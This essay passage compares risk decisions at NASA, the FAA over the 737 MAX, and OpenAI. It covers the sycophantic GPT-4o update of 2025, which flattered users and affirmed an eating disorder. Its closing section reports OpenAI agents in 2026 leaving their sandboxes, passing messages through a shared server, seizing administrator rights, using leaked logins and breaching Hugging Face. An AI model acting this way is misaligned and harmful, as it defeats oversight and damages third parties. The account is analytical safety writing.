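Hale decided to remove the PAL ramps. That left the ice-frost ramps, smaller pieces of foam that covered metal fittings on the tank. The heaviest piece known to have come off one of these in flight weighed about 0.09 pounds (40 g). Computer models suggested that pieces of up to 0.2 pounds could come off, and that a piece that size could cause catastrophic damage if it broke away at the worst time and place.

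NASA's engineers rated the danger "probable/catastrophic". Harwood (2006), in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*, explains that they thought the ramps would probably cause catastrophic damage at some point in about 100 flights. If "probable" means at least an even chance, and the risk is the same on every flight, the risk per flight is at least

1 − 0.5^(1/100) ≈ 0.7%.

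It would come to at least 11% over the roughly 17 flights NASA still planned, although NASA meant to replace the ramps before then.

At the readiness review in June 2006, Chris Scolese, NASA's chief engineer, and Bryan O'Connor, its chief of safety, both voted "no-go" because they wanted a new ramp design first. On the certificate, each wrote by hand that he was against launching but did not object to the flight going ahead, because the crew had a refuge.

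If foam damaged Discovery beyond repair, the astronauts could live on the space station until another shuttle collected them. O'Connor therefore accepted the risk of losing the crew, but he considered the risk of losing the vehicle just inside the unacceptable range. He thought only the head of the agency, not the shuttle programme, should be able to accept such a risk to the vehicle.

Mike Griffin, NASA's administrator, approved the launch. He disagreed with the "probable/catastrophic" rating, and argued that even a catastrophic strike would not stop the shuttle from reaching orbit. He also wanted to finish the station by the end of 2010, because the government would stop funding the shuttle after that. Griffin said openly that he was accepting a risk to the programme, and that he would not want to continue it after another major accident.

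Waiting would not have guaranteed a better ramp. According to Spaceflight Now, a large chunk had blown off a new design in a wind tunnel, while the old design lost only a little foam under similar conditions.

The refuge was the strongest part of Griffin's case, but it depended on a rescue shuttle, Atlantis, that would have had the same ramps, and NASA would not have had time to change them. O'Connor acknowledged that launching Atlantis would have been a difficult decision. Serious damage to Discovery would also have been evidence that engineers had underestimated the risk from the ramps, so the estimated risk to the rescue crew would have been higher than the one Discovery's crew had accepted.

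### An objection that was answered

The 2006 decision differed from the Challenger decision in what happened to the objections, as well as in its paperwork. Griffin attended the review and heard the objections himself, whereas Aldrich never learned of Thiokol's in 1986. O'Connor and Scolese kept their "no-go" votes, while Thiokol's managers had reversed their recommendation. Griffin also answered the two officials' concern about losing the shuttle, saying he accepted that risk because the crew could survive it. Thiokol's managers had never answered their engineers' concern about slow seals.

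The clearest sign that O'Connor's objection carried weight is that he accepted only the risk to the vehicle. His reasoning gave Griffin no grounds for flying if the crew had had nowhere to go. O'Connor also repeated in public that he had been "no go. Period", which he had no need to do if he wanted only to protect his employer. Still, a recorded objection can become a formality, and O'Connor and Scolese worked for Griffin. They partly defended him with their public statement, which appears in *NASA's Chief Engineer, Safety Officer Weigh in on STS-121 Launch Decision*, that NASA was accepting the risk "with its eyes wide open".

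The decision also set a precedent, because Discovery was the first shuttle to fly with a system NASA had formally rated an unacceptable risk. O'Connor said people had become somewhat more comfortable with the ramps, although nobody had changed the design. He attributed this to better data. Good data would justify more comfort, but engineers at Thiokol and Marshall had also believed they were learning about their joint.

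Discovery launched on 4 July 2006 and returned safely. NASA had already guarded against treating a safe return as proof that the ramps were safe. It had logged the ramp debris from the 2005 flight as an in-flight anomaly, which it had not done with the bipod foam in October 2002. In its slides for the June review, NASA (2006) listed the decision to fly with this debris as interim, covering only two flights.

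## The Boeing 787 grounded in 2013 and the 737 MAX kept flying in 2018

In 2002 NASA grounded its shuttles over cracked fuel lines but kept flying them after repeated foam loss. The FAA, the US regulator that certifies airliners and can ground them, was similarly inconsistent about the Boeing 787 and 737 MAX.

On 7 January 2013 a lithium battery caught fire on a Japan Airlines 787 in Boston, and a battery on a second 787 failed later that month. Nobody died, but the FAA grounded the 787 within days. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. The FAA let the MAX keep flying. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

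The FAA knew less about the cause when it grounded the 787 than when it let the 737 MAX keep flying. Investigators did not finish their report on the Boston fire until November 2014, almost two years after the fire. But nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an order that outlined the MAX's fault.

### A directive instead of a grounding

The MAX had flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which Boeing had added because larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. MCAS pushed the nose down when the aircraft appeared to be pitched too steeply upward. It relied on a single sensor, so a fault in that sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly.

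Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about the danger on 6 November. The next day the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a binding order to operators. In it, the FAA warned that a false sensor reading could lead to "significant altitude loss, and possible impact with terrain". It told pilots to use an existing checklist for a runaway stabilizer, an uncommanded movement of the tail surface that controls the aircraft's pitch. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation, quotes both documents.

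Neither document named MCAS. Boeing had left the system out of the pilots' manuals, with the FAA's agreement, and an FAA manager removed the only mention of it from the draft directive. Stephen Dickson, who became the FAA's administrator in August 2019, later said the agency had feared that an unfamiliar name would confuse pilots in an emergency. That was a reasonable concern about checklist wording, but the FAA could still have explained the system to pilots on the ground.

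On 27 November, Boeing officials met the union that represents American Airlines' pilots. One official called MCAS "a little bit of software" and estimated that a fix would take "maybe six weeks-ish". The officials denied that a single failure could bring the aircraft down, because they counted the trained pilot as part of the system. A union official replied that the Lion Air pilots had not even known that MCAS was on the aircraft.

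### The estimate of 15 crashes

On 3 December the FAA completed an estimate of the danger using its standard method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). The FAA's *TARAM Handbook* describes this as a way to calculate risk when a safety problem arises in aircraft already in service. In simplified form, the calculation is:

expected fatal accidents = time the fleet spends in service × rate at which the fault occurs × chance that the fault causes a crash.

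For the MAX, the FAA assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and that one crew in 100 would fail to respond properly. Even with the directive in place, it estimated more than 15 fatal accidents and 2,900 deaths over 30 years if nobody fixed the software, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives the figure as 15.4 accidents, but over a fleet lifetime of about 45 years.

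If 1% of crews failed to respond correctly and each of those crews lost its aircraft, 15.4 accidents imply 1,540 emergencies, or about one a week over 30 years. The FAA was counting on pilots to save the aircraft in all but about 15 of those emergencies.

Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, asked why the FAA had not grounded the MAX after this estimate. He said that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer fatal accidents. The FAA's best answer is that nobody planned to leave the software unchanged for 30 years. According to FlightGlobal, the agency expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019, and Dickson said the estimate was meant to help decide how quickly to require one.

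The risk that mattered was therefore the chance of a crash before the fix. The published figures allow a rough calculation. A fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years would spend 144,000 aircraft-years in service, so 15.4 accidents would be about one per 9,400 aircraft-years. If an average of 400 aircraft flew for the eight months from December to July, the expected number of accidents would be

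400 × 8/12 × 15.4/144,000 ≈ 0.03,

or about a 3% chance of a crash. This makes the decision easier to understand, although few passengers would knowingly accept a 3% chance that an airliner would crash because of a known fault. The result also depends heavily on the pilots:

| Crews that fail to respond properly | Fatal accidents over the fleet's life | Chance of a crash before the fix |
|---|---|---|
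| 1 in 100 | 15 | 3% |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 25% |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 76% |

The MAX's record gave some reason to doubt the FAA's estimate in the first row. The aircraft had entered service 17 months before the Lion Air crash, and about 240 were flying by the time of the crash. Even if all 240 had been flying from the first day, they would have flown only 340 aircraft-years. At the FAA's estimated rate, the chance of a crash in that time was less than 4%. One crash can't establish a rate, and the Lion Air crew did not have the directive. But the FAA's estimate was plausible only if the directive had made pilots much more likely to cope, or if the first crash had been very bad luck.

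The FAA maintained that such studies often overstate the danger, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Clear from the beginning’*. Regulators also have to accept some risk. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) states that "the only absolutely safe aircraft is one that is out of service." Its expert panel still made 13 recommendations for improving the method. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* reports that the FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 estimate with the panel.

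### Four seconds

In its estimate, the FAA assumed that pilots would fail 1% of the time. Boeing had assumed when certifying the MAX that pilots would react within four seconds, the time in which FAA guidance says they should recognise a runaway stabilizer and respond. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, found that Boeing had not allowed for the many alarms that a false sensor reading would set off at once.

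Boeing had evidence that pilots might need more than four seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS. In late 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and described the outcome as "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had mentioned this test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but found no evidence that the company had told the FAA or the airlines. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, said he learned of the result only in 2020, while preparing for his interview with the committee.

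The committee's staff thought the 1% figure was much too low, largely because of this test. One slow response in a simulator is not enough to produce a better estimate, and pilots had since been told in the directive what to look for. But the test was relevant evidence, and the FAA's analysts apparently did not have it.

Other research suggested that four seconds was optimistic. A 2016 dissertation from the University of North Dakota concluded that pilots take 30 to 60 seconds to regain their full mental abilities after a sudden shock. Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress that the startle effect is "real and it is huge". Pilots could learn from the directive which checklist to use, but it could do much less to prepare them for the shock.

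Pilots' reaction times remained contentious after the second crash. The FAA ran simulator tests of how quickly pilots responded to an MCAS failure to decide whether the MAX could return to service. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced these tests.

### Waiting for the software

An FAA review board considered the risk estimate on 11 December. Boeing later told FlightGlobal that the board had judged the directive and the company's bulletin sufficient until new software was ready. Boeing also said that its own risk analysis was consistent with the FAA's, and that both organizations had followed the established process.

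Company slides in the record of a December 2019 hearing (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) show that Boeing's safety board had also come to take the fault more seriously. On 6 November 2018 the board put the fault in a category called "other". It later reclassified the fault as a threat to the safety of the aircraft, because the chance that a crew would respond wrongly and be unable to land safely was greater than one in a billion per flight.

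Boeing and the FAA had both noticed the fault and judged it serious. An FAA representative said afterwards that it had been "clear from the beginning that an unsafe condition existed". But they treated the directive as a substitute for grounding the plane, and such a temporary measure becomes riskier as the repair takes longer and the fleet grows. The six weeks Boeing had given for the repair became more than seven months in the FAA's plan. Between the two crashes, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAXs, bringing the fleet to 387.

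It is unclear how far up the FAA the estimate went. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of safety, said that he knew the method but not the details of this analysis. The FAA would not tell the House committee which other senior officials had known about it. On 14 February 2019 Bahrami briefed DeFazio and a colleague on the Lion Air crash, which FAA officials described as a "one-off", although the agency's analysts had predicted another fatal accident about every two years if the software stayed as it was.

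Meanwhile, Boeing proposed on 30 January that pilots moving to the MAX from the previous 737 should only have to read about MCAS. On 1 March, nine days before the Ethiopian Airlines crash, the FAA agreed to evaluate the proposal but doubted that reading would be enough training, since a pilot might forget the material or never read it.

### Three days in March

On 11 March, the day after the second crash, the FAA told other countries' regulators that it had no data on which to "draw any conclusions or take any actions". By the next day authorities in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Malaysia, Mongolia, Oman and Singapore had grounded the MAX. Airlines in several other countries, including Brazil, India and South Korea, had stopped flying it too.

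The FAA still refused to ground the MAX. At 6:10 p.m. on 12 March, Daniel Elwell, its acting administrator, said that the agency's review had shown "no systemic performance issues" and had given no basis for a grounding. He added that no other authority had provided data that would justify one.

On the morning of 13 March, Boeing showed Bahrami the flight paths of the two aircraft laid over each other, and they were similar. Investigators had also found a part in the wreckage showing that the Ethiopian aircraft's wing flaps had been retracted, a condition in which MCAS could operate. Bahrami went to Elwell's office and told him, "We need to ground the fleet." The FAA issued the order at 3 p.m.

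The FAA's *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX*, its testimony to Congress in May 2019, said that "data-driven decision making" had guided its response to both crashes. Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns* quotes the agency as saying that it completed another risk analysis on 12 March and that investigators worked overnight on satellite data. No third aircraft crashed while the FAA waited. The agency had some grounds for waiting, because two accidents soon after take-off can have different causes, and a regulator that grounded aircraft whenever other countries did would be giving up its own judgement.

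However, the FAA did not need proof that the crashes had the same cause to ground the MAX. It had known of a dangerous fault since November and had been relying on pilots to handle it. When a second new MAX crashed within five months, the FAA had reason to doubt that pilots could handle it, even before it had the flight data. The FAA still waited for evidence that the aircraft was unsafe, which other regulators no longer required.

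According to ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*, which reproduces a Wall Street Journal article, industry officials estimated that the MAX had suffered about two fatal crashes per million flights by the time of the grounding. That was about 20 times the rate of the previous 737, which had suffered one per ten million. The MAX figure came from unofficial data, and two crashes are a small sample.

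### Why the FAA stopped one aircraft and not the other

Two decisions are too few to isolate a cause, especially since investigators studied the second closely because it ended in disaster. Still, some explanations for keeping the MAX flying are less convincing once the 787 grounding is considered.

One explanation is that the FAA had delegated too much of its certification work. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, the FAA lets a manufacturer's employees do some of this work on its behalf. In a 2016 survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who did this work said they had experienced undue pressure from colleagues or managers. Boeing's CEO, Dennis Muilenburg, emphasized instead that 97% of employees in the survey understood how to report such pressure.

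The FAA's representatives inside Boeing could still spot problems. In June 2016 one of them, who was checking Boeing's design, asked what would happen if the sensor that fed MCAS gave a false reading. A Boeing engineer told him that the system would shut down immediately, but it did not do so on the Lion Air flight.

Delegation also left the FAA poorly prepared to respond to the crash. According to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that FAA engineers "did not have a full understanding of MCAS" until after the accident. They began asking Boeing detailed questions in January 2019. By then the directive had been in force for about two months, and the FAA had already decided it was sufficient.

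The House committee blamed "regulatory capture", meaning that the FAA had come to serve the company it was supposed to regulate. Barkett and colleagues write that trust between Boeing and the FAA had replaced independent checks, and they see a similar problem in AI developers that test their own models. But the NTSB had already found inadequate testing, weak FAA oversight and mistaken technical assumptions when it investigated the 787 battery. Weak oversight helps explain how both aircraft entered service with serious faults, but not why the FAA promptly grounded only the 787.

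Commercial pressure does not fully explain the difference either, because the FAA grounded the 787 even though doing so also threatened Boeing's business. Barkett and colleagues trace the MAX to Boeing's rivalry with Airbus, which had announced the competing A320neo. Modifying the 737 was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft, and would spare airlines the cost of simulator training. Boeing therefore had a strong reason to treat MCAS as a minor change that pilots could read about. It also kept building 52 MAXs a month until April 2019.

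Muilenburg told the House committee that Boeing faced competitive pressure every day but that this "never, never takes priority over safety". The committee's staff concluded that schedules and costs had influenced the MAX's design and production. Their evidence about the design is more directly relevant to the crashes. Ed Pierson, who had warned Boeing's leaders about the pace of work at the factory, said he knew of no specific production fault that had contributed to either crash.

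The most convincing difference is that people could explain the Lion Air crash without concluding that the aircraft had to be grounded. They could blame the pilots for not using a standard checklist, and they could also point to at least three missed opportunities to catch the faulty sensor. House investigators asked Bahrami whether the FAA's discoveries after the crash, including MCAS's reliance on one sensor, had raised serious red flags for him. He replied, "No, it did not", because the design depended on pilots to intervene.

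That explanation also offered an easy temporary remedy, reminding pilots of the checklist. A similar remedy would have been much harder to justify for a battery fire with no known cause. A partial explanation of a failure can therefore keep an aircraft in service when it would have been grounded if nobody could explain the failure at all.

In a December 2018 presentation to the FAA, Boeing listed several gaps in its analysis of MCAS but found no violation of the regulations. A draft FAA review in February 2019 also found no violation. The House committee concluded from these findings that if an aircraft could comply with the rules and still crash twice in less than five months, the rules were inadequate.

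Dickson defended the decision at the December 2019 hearing, though he had not been at the FAA when it was made. According to Aerospace America, he said the agency had thought the directive would be enough. But he also told the committee that in December 2018 "we really didn't know what the root cause of the accident" was. In later written answers, he said that after the crash the FAA had known that a faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down, and had already decided to require a design change. These defences undermine each other, because if the FAA did not know the cause, it had little reason to trust that a checklist would prevent another crash, and if it did, it was knowingly letting airlines fly an unsafe aircraft.

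## GPT-4o in April 2025: testers' doubts against favourable metrics

In December 2018 the FAA let airlines keep flying the 737 MAX despite a calculation that weighed against leaving its software unchanged. When OpenAI was considering an update to ChatGPT in April 2025, the metrics instead supported release, and the doubts came from testers who thought the new version felt slightly wrong.

OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that the updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered them and endorsed their ideas whatever the merits. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation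 based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. More worryingly, *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and got them.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's short statement announcing that it had withdrawn the update. Simon Willison, a software developer who follows AI closely, told Fortune (2025) that people might make important decisions based on advice that was only meant to make them feel good.

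On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about a day. On 2 May OpenAI published a much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Willison (2025), who had found the first statement "relatively thin", compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage.

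### A reward for pleasing users

To build a chat model, OpenAI takes a model that has already learned from a large body of data and trains it further on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses to a prompt and training makes those that score well on several reward signals more likely. The signals measure things like whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The relative weight of each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

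The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable to try because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. Two proposed changes would each move 20% of the total weight from the main signal to users' ratings.

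| Weight on users' ratings | Reward for the candid answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (neither change) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 20% (either change alone) | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 40% (both changes) | 0.64 | 0.66 |

In the example, training still favours candour after either change alone, and favours flattery only after both. OpenAI's actual changes were more varied, and included better use of memory and fresher data, so the example doesn't show the real weights. The company also called its explanation an early assessment.

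### The checks before release

OpenAI described four kinds of check that a new version had to go through:

1. In offline evaluations, staff score the model's answers to fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths and coding, and on its personality.
2. In spot checks, experienced model designers spend a long time using the model and judge whether it behaves as OpenAI wants. Staff call these "vibe checks".
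3. In safety evaluations, staff test mainly for harm that a malicious user could do, and for bad answers on subjects such as suicide and health. A failure here can block the launch.
4. In an A/B test, a small number of users get the new version, and OpenAI compares their ratings, preferences and usage with those of people using the old one.

OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (false statements presented as fact), but it mostly used the results to track progress and did not let them directly block a launch. It had no test for sycophancy in this process, although its published guidelines for the model discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

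The April candidate, known internally as HH, did well in the offline evaluations. It also stood out in the A/B test, where users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily. The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did its vibe check and said HH felt off. If Hill and Valentino-DeVries have the order right, the team raised these doubts after the favourable results came in.

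The accounts differ on how clear those doubts were. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion was left out of the formal test results. In that case, what some staff understood about the problem didn't reach the people making the decision, much as NASA engineers' doubts disappeared from the charts at the agency's top-level reviews.

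Even by OpenAI's own account, the people who decided to launch the update knew that some testers were uneasy about it. The company considered holding it back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", but launched it because the users in the trial had liked it. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call".

### Why the doubt lost

The case for release was supported by numbers that were easy to judge, because the new version only had to do better than the old one. The testers' doubts were not measured, and nobody had decided beforehand how many testers would have to be uneasy, or how uneasy, to delay a launch.

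Thiokol's engineers were in a similar position when NASA's managers asked them to quantify their concern about the cold. Neither group had a figure, because its organization had not done the necessary tests. But the engineers proposed a limit of 53°F, and they were warning of a catastrophe. The GPT-4o testers' "slightly off" was a much weaker warning, and a manager who stopped a release whenever somebody had that impression might never release anything.

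Still, the favourable numbers were a poor answer to this particular doubt. Users like flattery, so a sycophantic model could be expected to do well in a test of what users like. Suppose the testers' comments had persuaded a manager that there was a 30% chance of a serious sycophancy problem. Suppose also that users would prefer the update with probability 0.8 if it had the problem and 0.6 if it did not. Once the trial showed that they preferred it, the chance of a problem should have been

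0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.36.

The good result should have made the manager slightly more worried that the model was sycophantic. Under other assumptions the probability of sycophancy could fall, but it would fall far only if users were much less likely to prefer a sycophantic model, and there was little reason to expect that.

The return rate had the same weakness. By April 2025 it had become an important measure of success at OpenAI, whose head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, had come from consumer technology companies. Yet when OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month, starting in autumn 2024, they found that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since people who are already struggling may turn to a chatbot more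 often. Still, a rise in daily use could not by itself show that an update was good for users.

A small trial can also easily miss changes in rare harms. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a trial of 100,000 users would include 70 such people. If an update raised the number by a tenth, the trial would include seven more, a difference that chance alone would often produce between two groups. Across all of ChatGPT's users, the same increase would affect 56,000 more people. The trial's users could supply thousands of ratings, so OpenAI could measure their preferences far more precisely than any harm of this kind.

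OpenAI could have set a threshold for the testers' doubts without quantifying their feelings. For example, it could have agreed that if two out of five testers objected, the release would wait until somebody had found out why. Such a rule would sometimes delay a good update, but delaying a change to a chatbot's personality by a week would probably have done little harm.

### Withdrawn in days, but to what?

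OpenAI corrected the fault much faster than NASA or the FAA had corrected theirs. It decided to undo the rollout less than three days after completing it. The company then published a detailed account of its mistake, acknowledging that its testers' doubts had been more accurate than its metrics.

OpenAI could act quickly partly because an earlier version was ready to use, and restoring it took a day. This also made releasing the update more defensible than launching a shuttle, because a company that can withdraw a product quickly has less need to be certain beforehand. However, a withdrawal cannot undo what has already happened to the people who used the product.

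The fault had also become much more visible by the weekend, when users were publishing examples that anybody could recognise as ridiculous. Before the launch it was only an impression shared by a few experts, so OpenAI's decision to launch is not a clear case of ignoring a blatant failure, and the company withdrew the update once the failure was obvious.

But the version OpenAI restored had the same fault in a milder form. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose that version's improvements in maths, science and coding. In its public statement, the company said the restored version had "more balanced behavior", which was true in comparison with HH.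 Similarly, one very bad case of erosion in the shuttle's nozzle joints had made later cases look ordinary.

Warning signs had also appeared before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked some of his staff to look into them. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress. The company therefore could not tell how common such conversations were.

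The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was in use for only a few days, so it cannot explain most of these cases, and we cannot tell from them how many of the crises would have happened without the chatbot. But they suggest that withdrawing HH dealt with only the most visible part of a larger problem.

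### Has the promise held?

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability and personality, based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". This policy would have changed the April decision if somebody had judged the testers' impressions strong enough to block the launch.

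OpenAI did start measuring sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with its next major model in August, gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. These improvements are substantial, and the company was able to measure the fault within months of deciding to. Soon after the withdrawal, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had asked what a test for sycophancy would have shown if the company had run one. A company also has to decide what result would count as a failure, and the card's discussion of sycophancy gives no score that would have stopped the launch.

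Many users disliked GPT-5 and missed the old model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that Altman immediately brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. In October he announced a version of ChatGPT that would behave more like GPT-4o for people who wanted it. OpenAI had restored a model with nearly three times the sycophancy score of its replacement. This did not strictly break the promise, which concerned new launches, and there is a case for letting adults choose a warmer chatbot. Altman said that the company had by then mitigated the serious mental health problems. But OpenAI was also under strong commercial pressure. Turley told employees in October that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily use 5% by the end of the year.

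The promise had a more direct test later that autumn. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the company had added evaluations for mental health and emotional reliance to its pre-launch safety review. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on both than the October version it was replacing, though better than the August version. The trial with real users also suggested a decline on emotional reliance, with low statistical confidence. OpenAI launched the model and said it would keep investigating.

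That may have been sensible, because the declines were small and the mental health result in the trial was slightly better. But without a published threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI applied its rule and the model passed, or the rule had no effect. Small declines can also add up if OpenAI keeps accepting them, as the accepted O-ring damage did at NASA.

The evidence conflicted again with a later model, GPT-5.3 Instant. VentureBeat noted that its safety card showed declines in the self-harm and sexual content categories. OpenAI answered that a trial with users had shown no increase in bad responses about self-harm, and promised to investigate the disagreement after launch. Once more, a favourable trial outweighed a worrying result from another test. But the company had used the trial to check for the harm in question, not only whether users liked the model. That is an improvement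 on April 2025, although small trials remain weak evidence about rare harms.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found more deception than in its predecessor, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026). This is the clearest sign that bad behaviour can now block a launch, but in this case test results supported the doubts. OpenAI has not yet reported blocking a launch because its testers were uneasy when the metrics were favourable.

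## OpenAI's agents before the Hugging Face breach, May to July 2026

In late May 2026 and again on 27 June, OpenAI's staff saw that AI models the company was training and testing had reached the internet without permission and were leaving one another messages. This was much more definite evidence than the testers who doubted the GPT-4o update had about a year earlier, when they had only an impression to go on. OpenAI continued the training and testing. Between 11 and 13 July, its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

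OpenAI described these events in a technical report on 26 August 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, covers how the models behaved. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

### The sandbox and the shared server

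OpenAI was running the models as agents, which work through tasks on their own using tools such as a command line or a browser. Each agent had a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a model under test away from other systems. Many tasks required extra software, so OpenAI let the agents download it from an internal server that could fetch software from the internet. The agents shared login details for this server, so they could all leave files there, even though OpenAI wanted to keep them apart.

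The July breach began with an evaluation called ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can break into software by exploiting a particular weakness. The model proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI turned off some of its usual safeguards for these tests because it wanted to measure everything the models could do.

Some of the tasks may have no solution. The creators of ExploitGym estimate that nobody could break into 30–40% of its target programs by the intended route, according to Wijk and colleagues. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another in July. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

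(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47.

### What an internal team saw in May

On 8 May an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using online files it could not reach. OpenAI had made the task impossible by mistake. The agent tried to get out through the software server, failed, and happened to leave a file there. Four days later another agent, which needed a different file, left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. More agents came across such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. The agents used login details OpenAI had given them, so they did not have to exploit any flaw.

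By 26 May agents had also found a flaw in the server that let them reach the internet, partly by using information from the message board. OpenAI says that at about that time an internal team observed both an agent using the board and "instances of disallowed internet access". The company has not said which team this was, what it concluded or whom it told.

In a more serious incident on 26 May, agents found login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and used them to create files on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has not said whether the team saw this. It has no evidence that the incident led to the July breach, but it happened on the same company's site more than six weeks earlier.

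### The alert of 27 June

On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run obtained administrator rights on the server. The next day a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

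OpenAI does not give the responders' reasons. They may not have known about the administrator rights, which OpenAI says its staff discovered on 5 July. But they already knew that agents were communicating through a server meant for downloading software and using it to reach other systems. Over the next week the agents ran their own programs on the server, which gave them lasting control of it.

### A stop of two days

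Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the server crashed it. When responders investigated the next day, they found an unauthorised user account and other signs that somebody had gained administrator control. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' login details and built a replacement. OpenAI also told the software's maker about the flaw. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

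The responders fixed the flaw they found but did not address the agents' tendency to look for flaws. OpenAI says the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders" handling the incident. Rebuilding the server incidentally erased the messages.

The first run after the restart that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. Just over three hours later, agents were on the internet again. By the following afternoon they had set up another message board on the rebuilt server. Clearing the server did not remove what the main model involved had learned, because OpenAI had trained that model during the weeks when its agents could use the old board and reach the internet.

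### The breach and its discovery

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins on the internet and shared them with the other agents. The next day agents used these logins and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to start running their own commands there. In under 13 hours they went from a foothold in one program to administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They eventually ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes and downloaded four private collections of its code.

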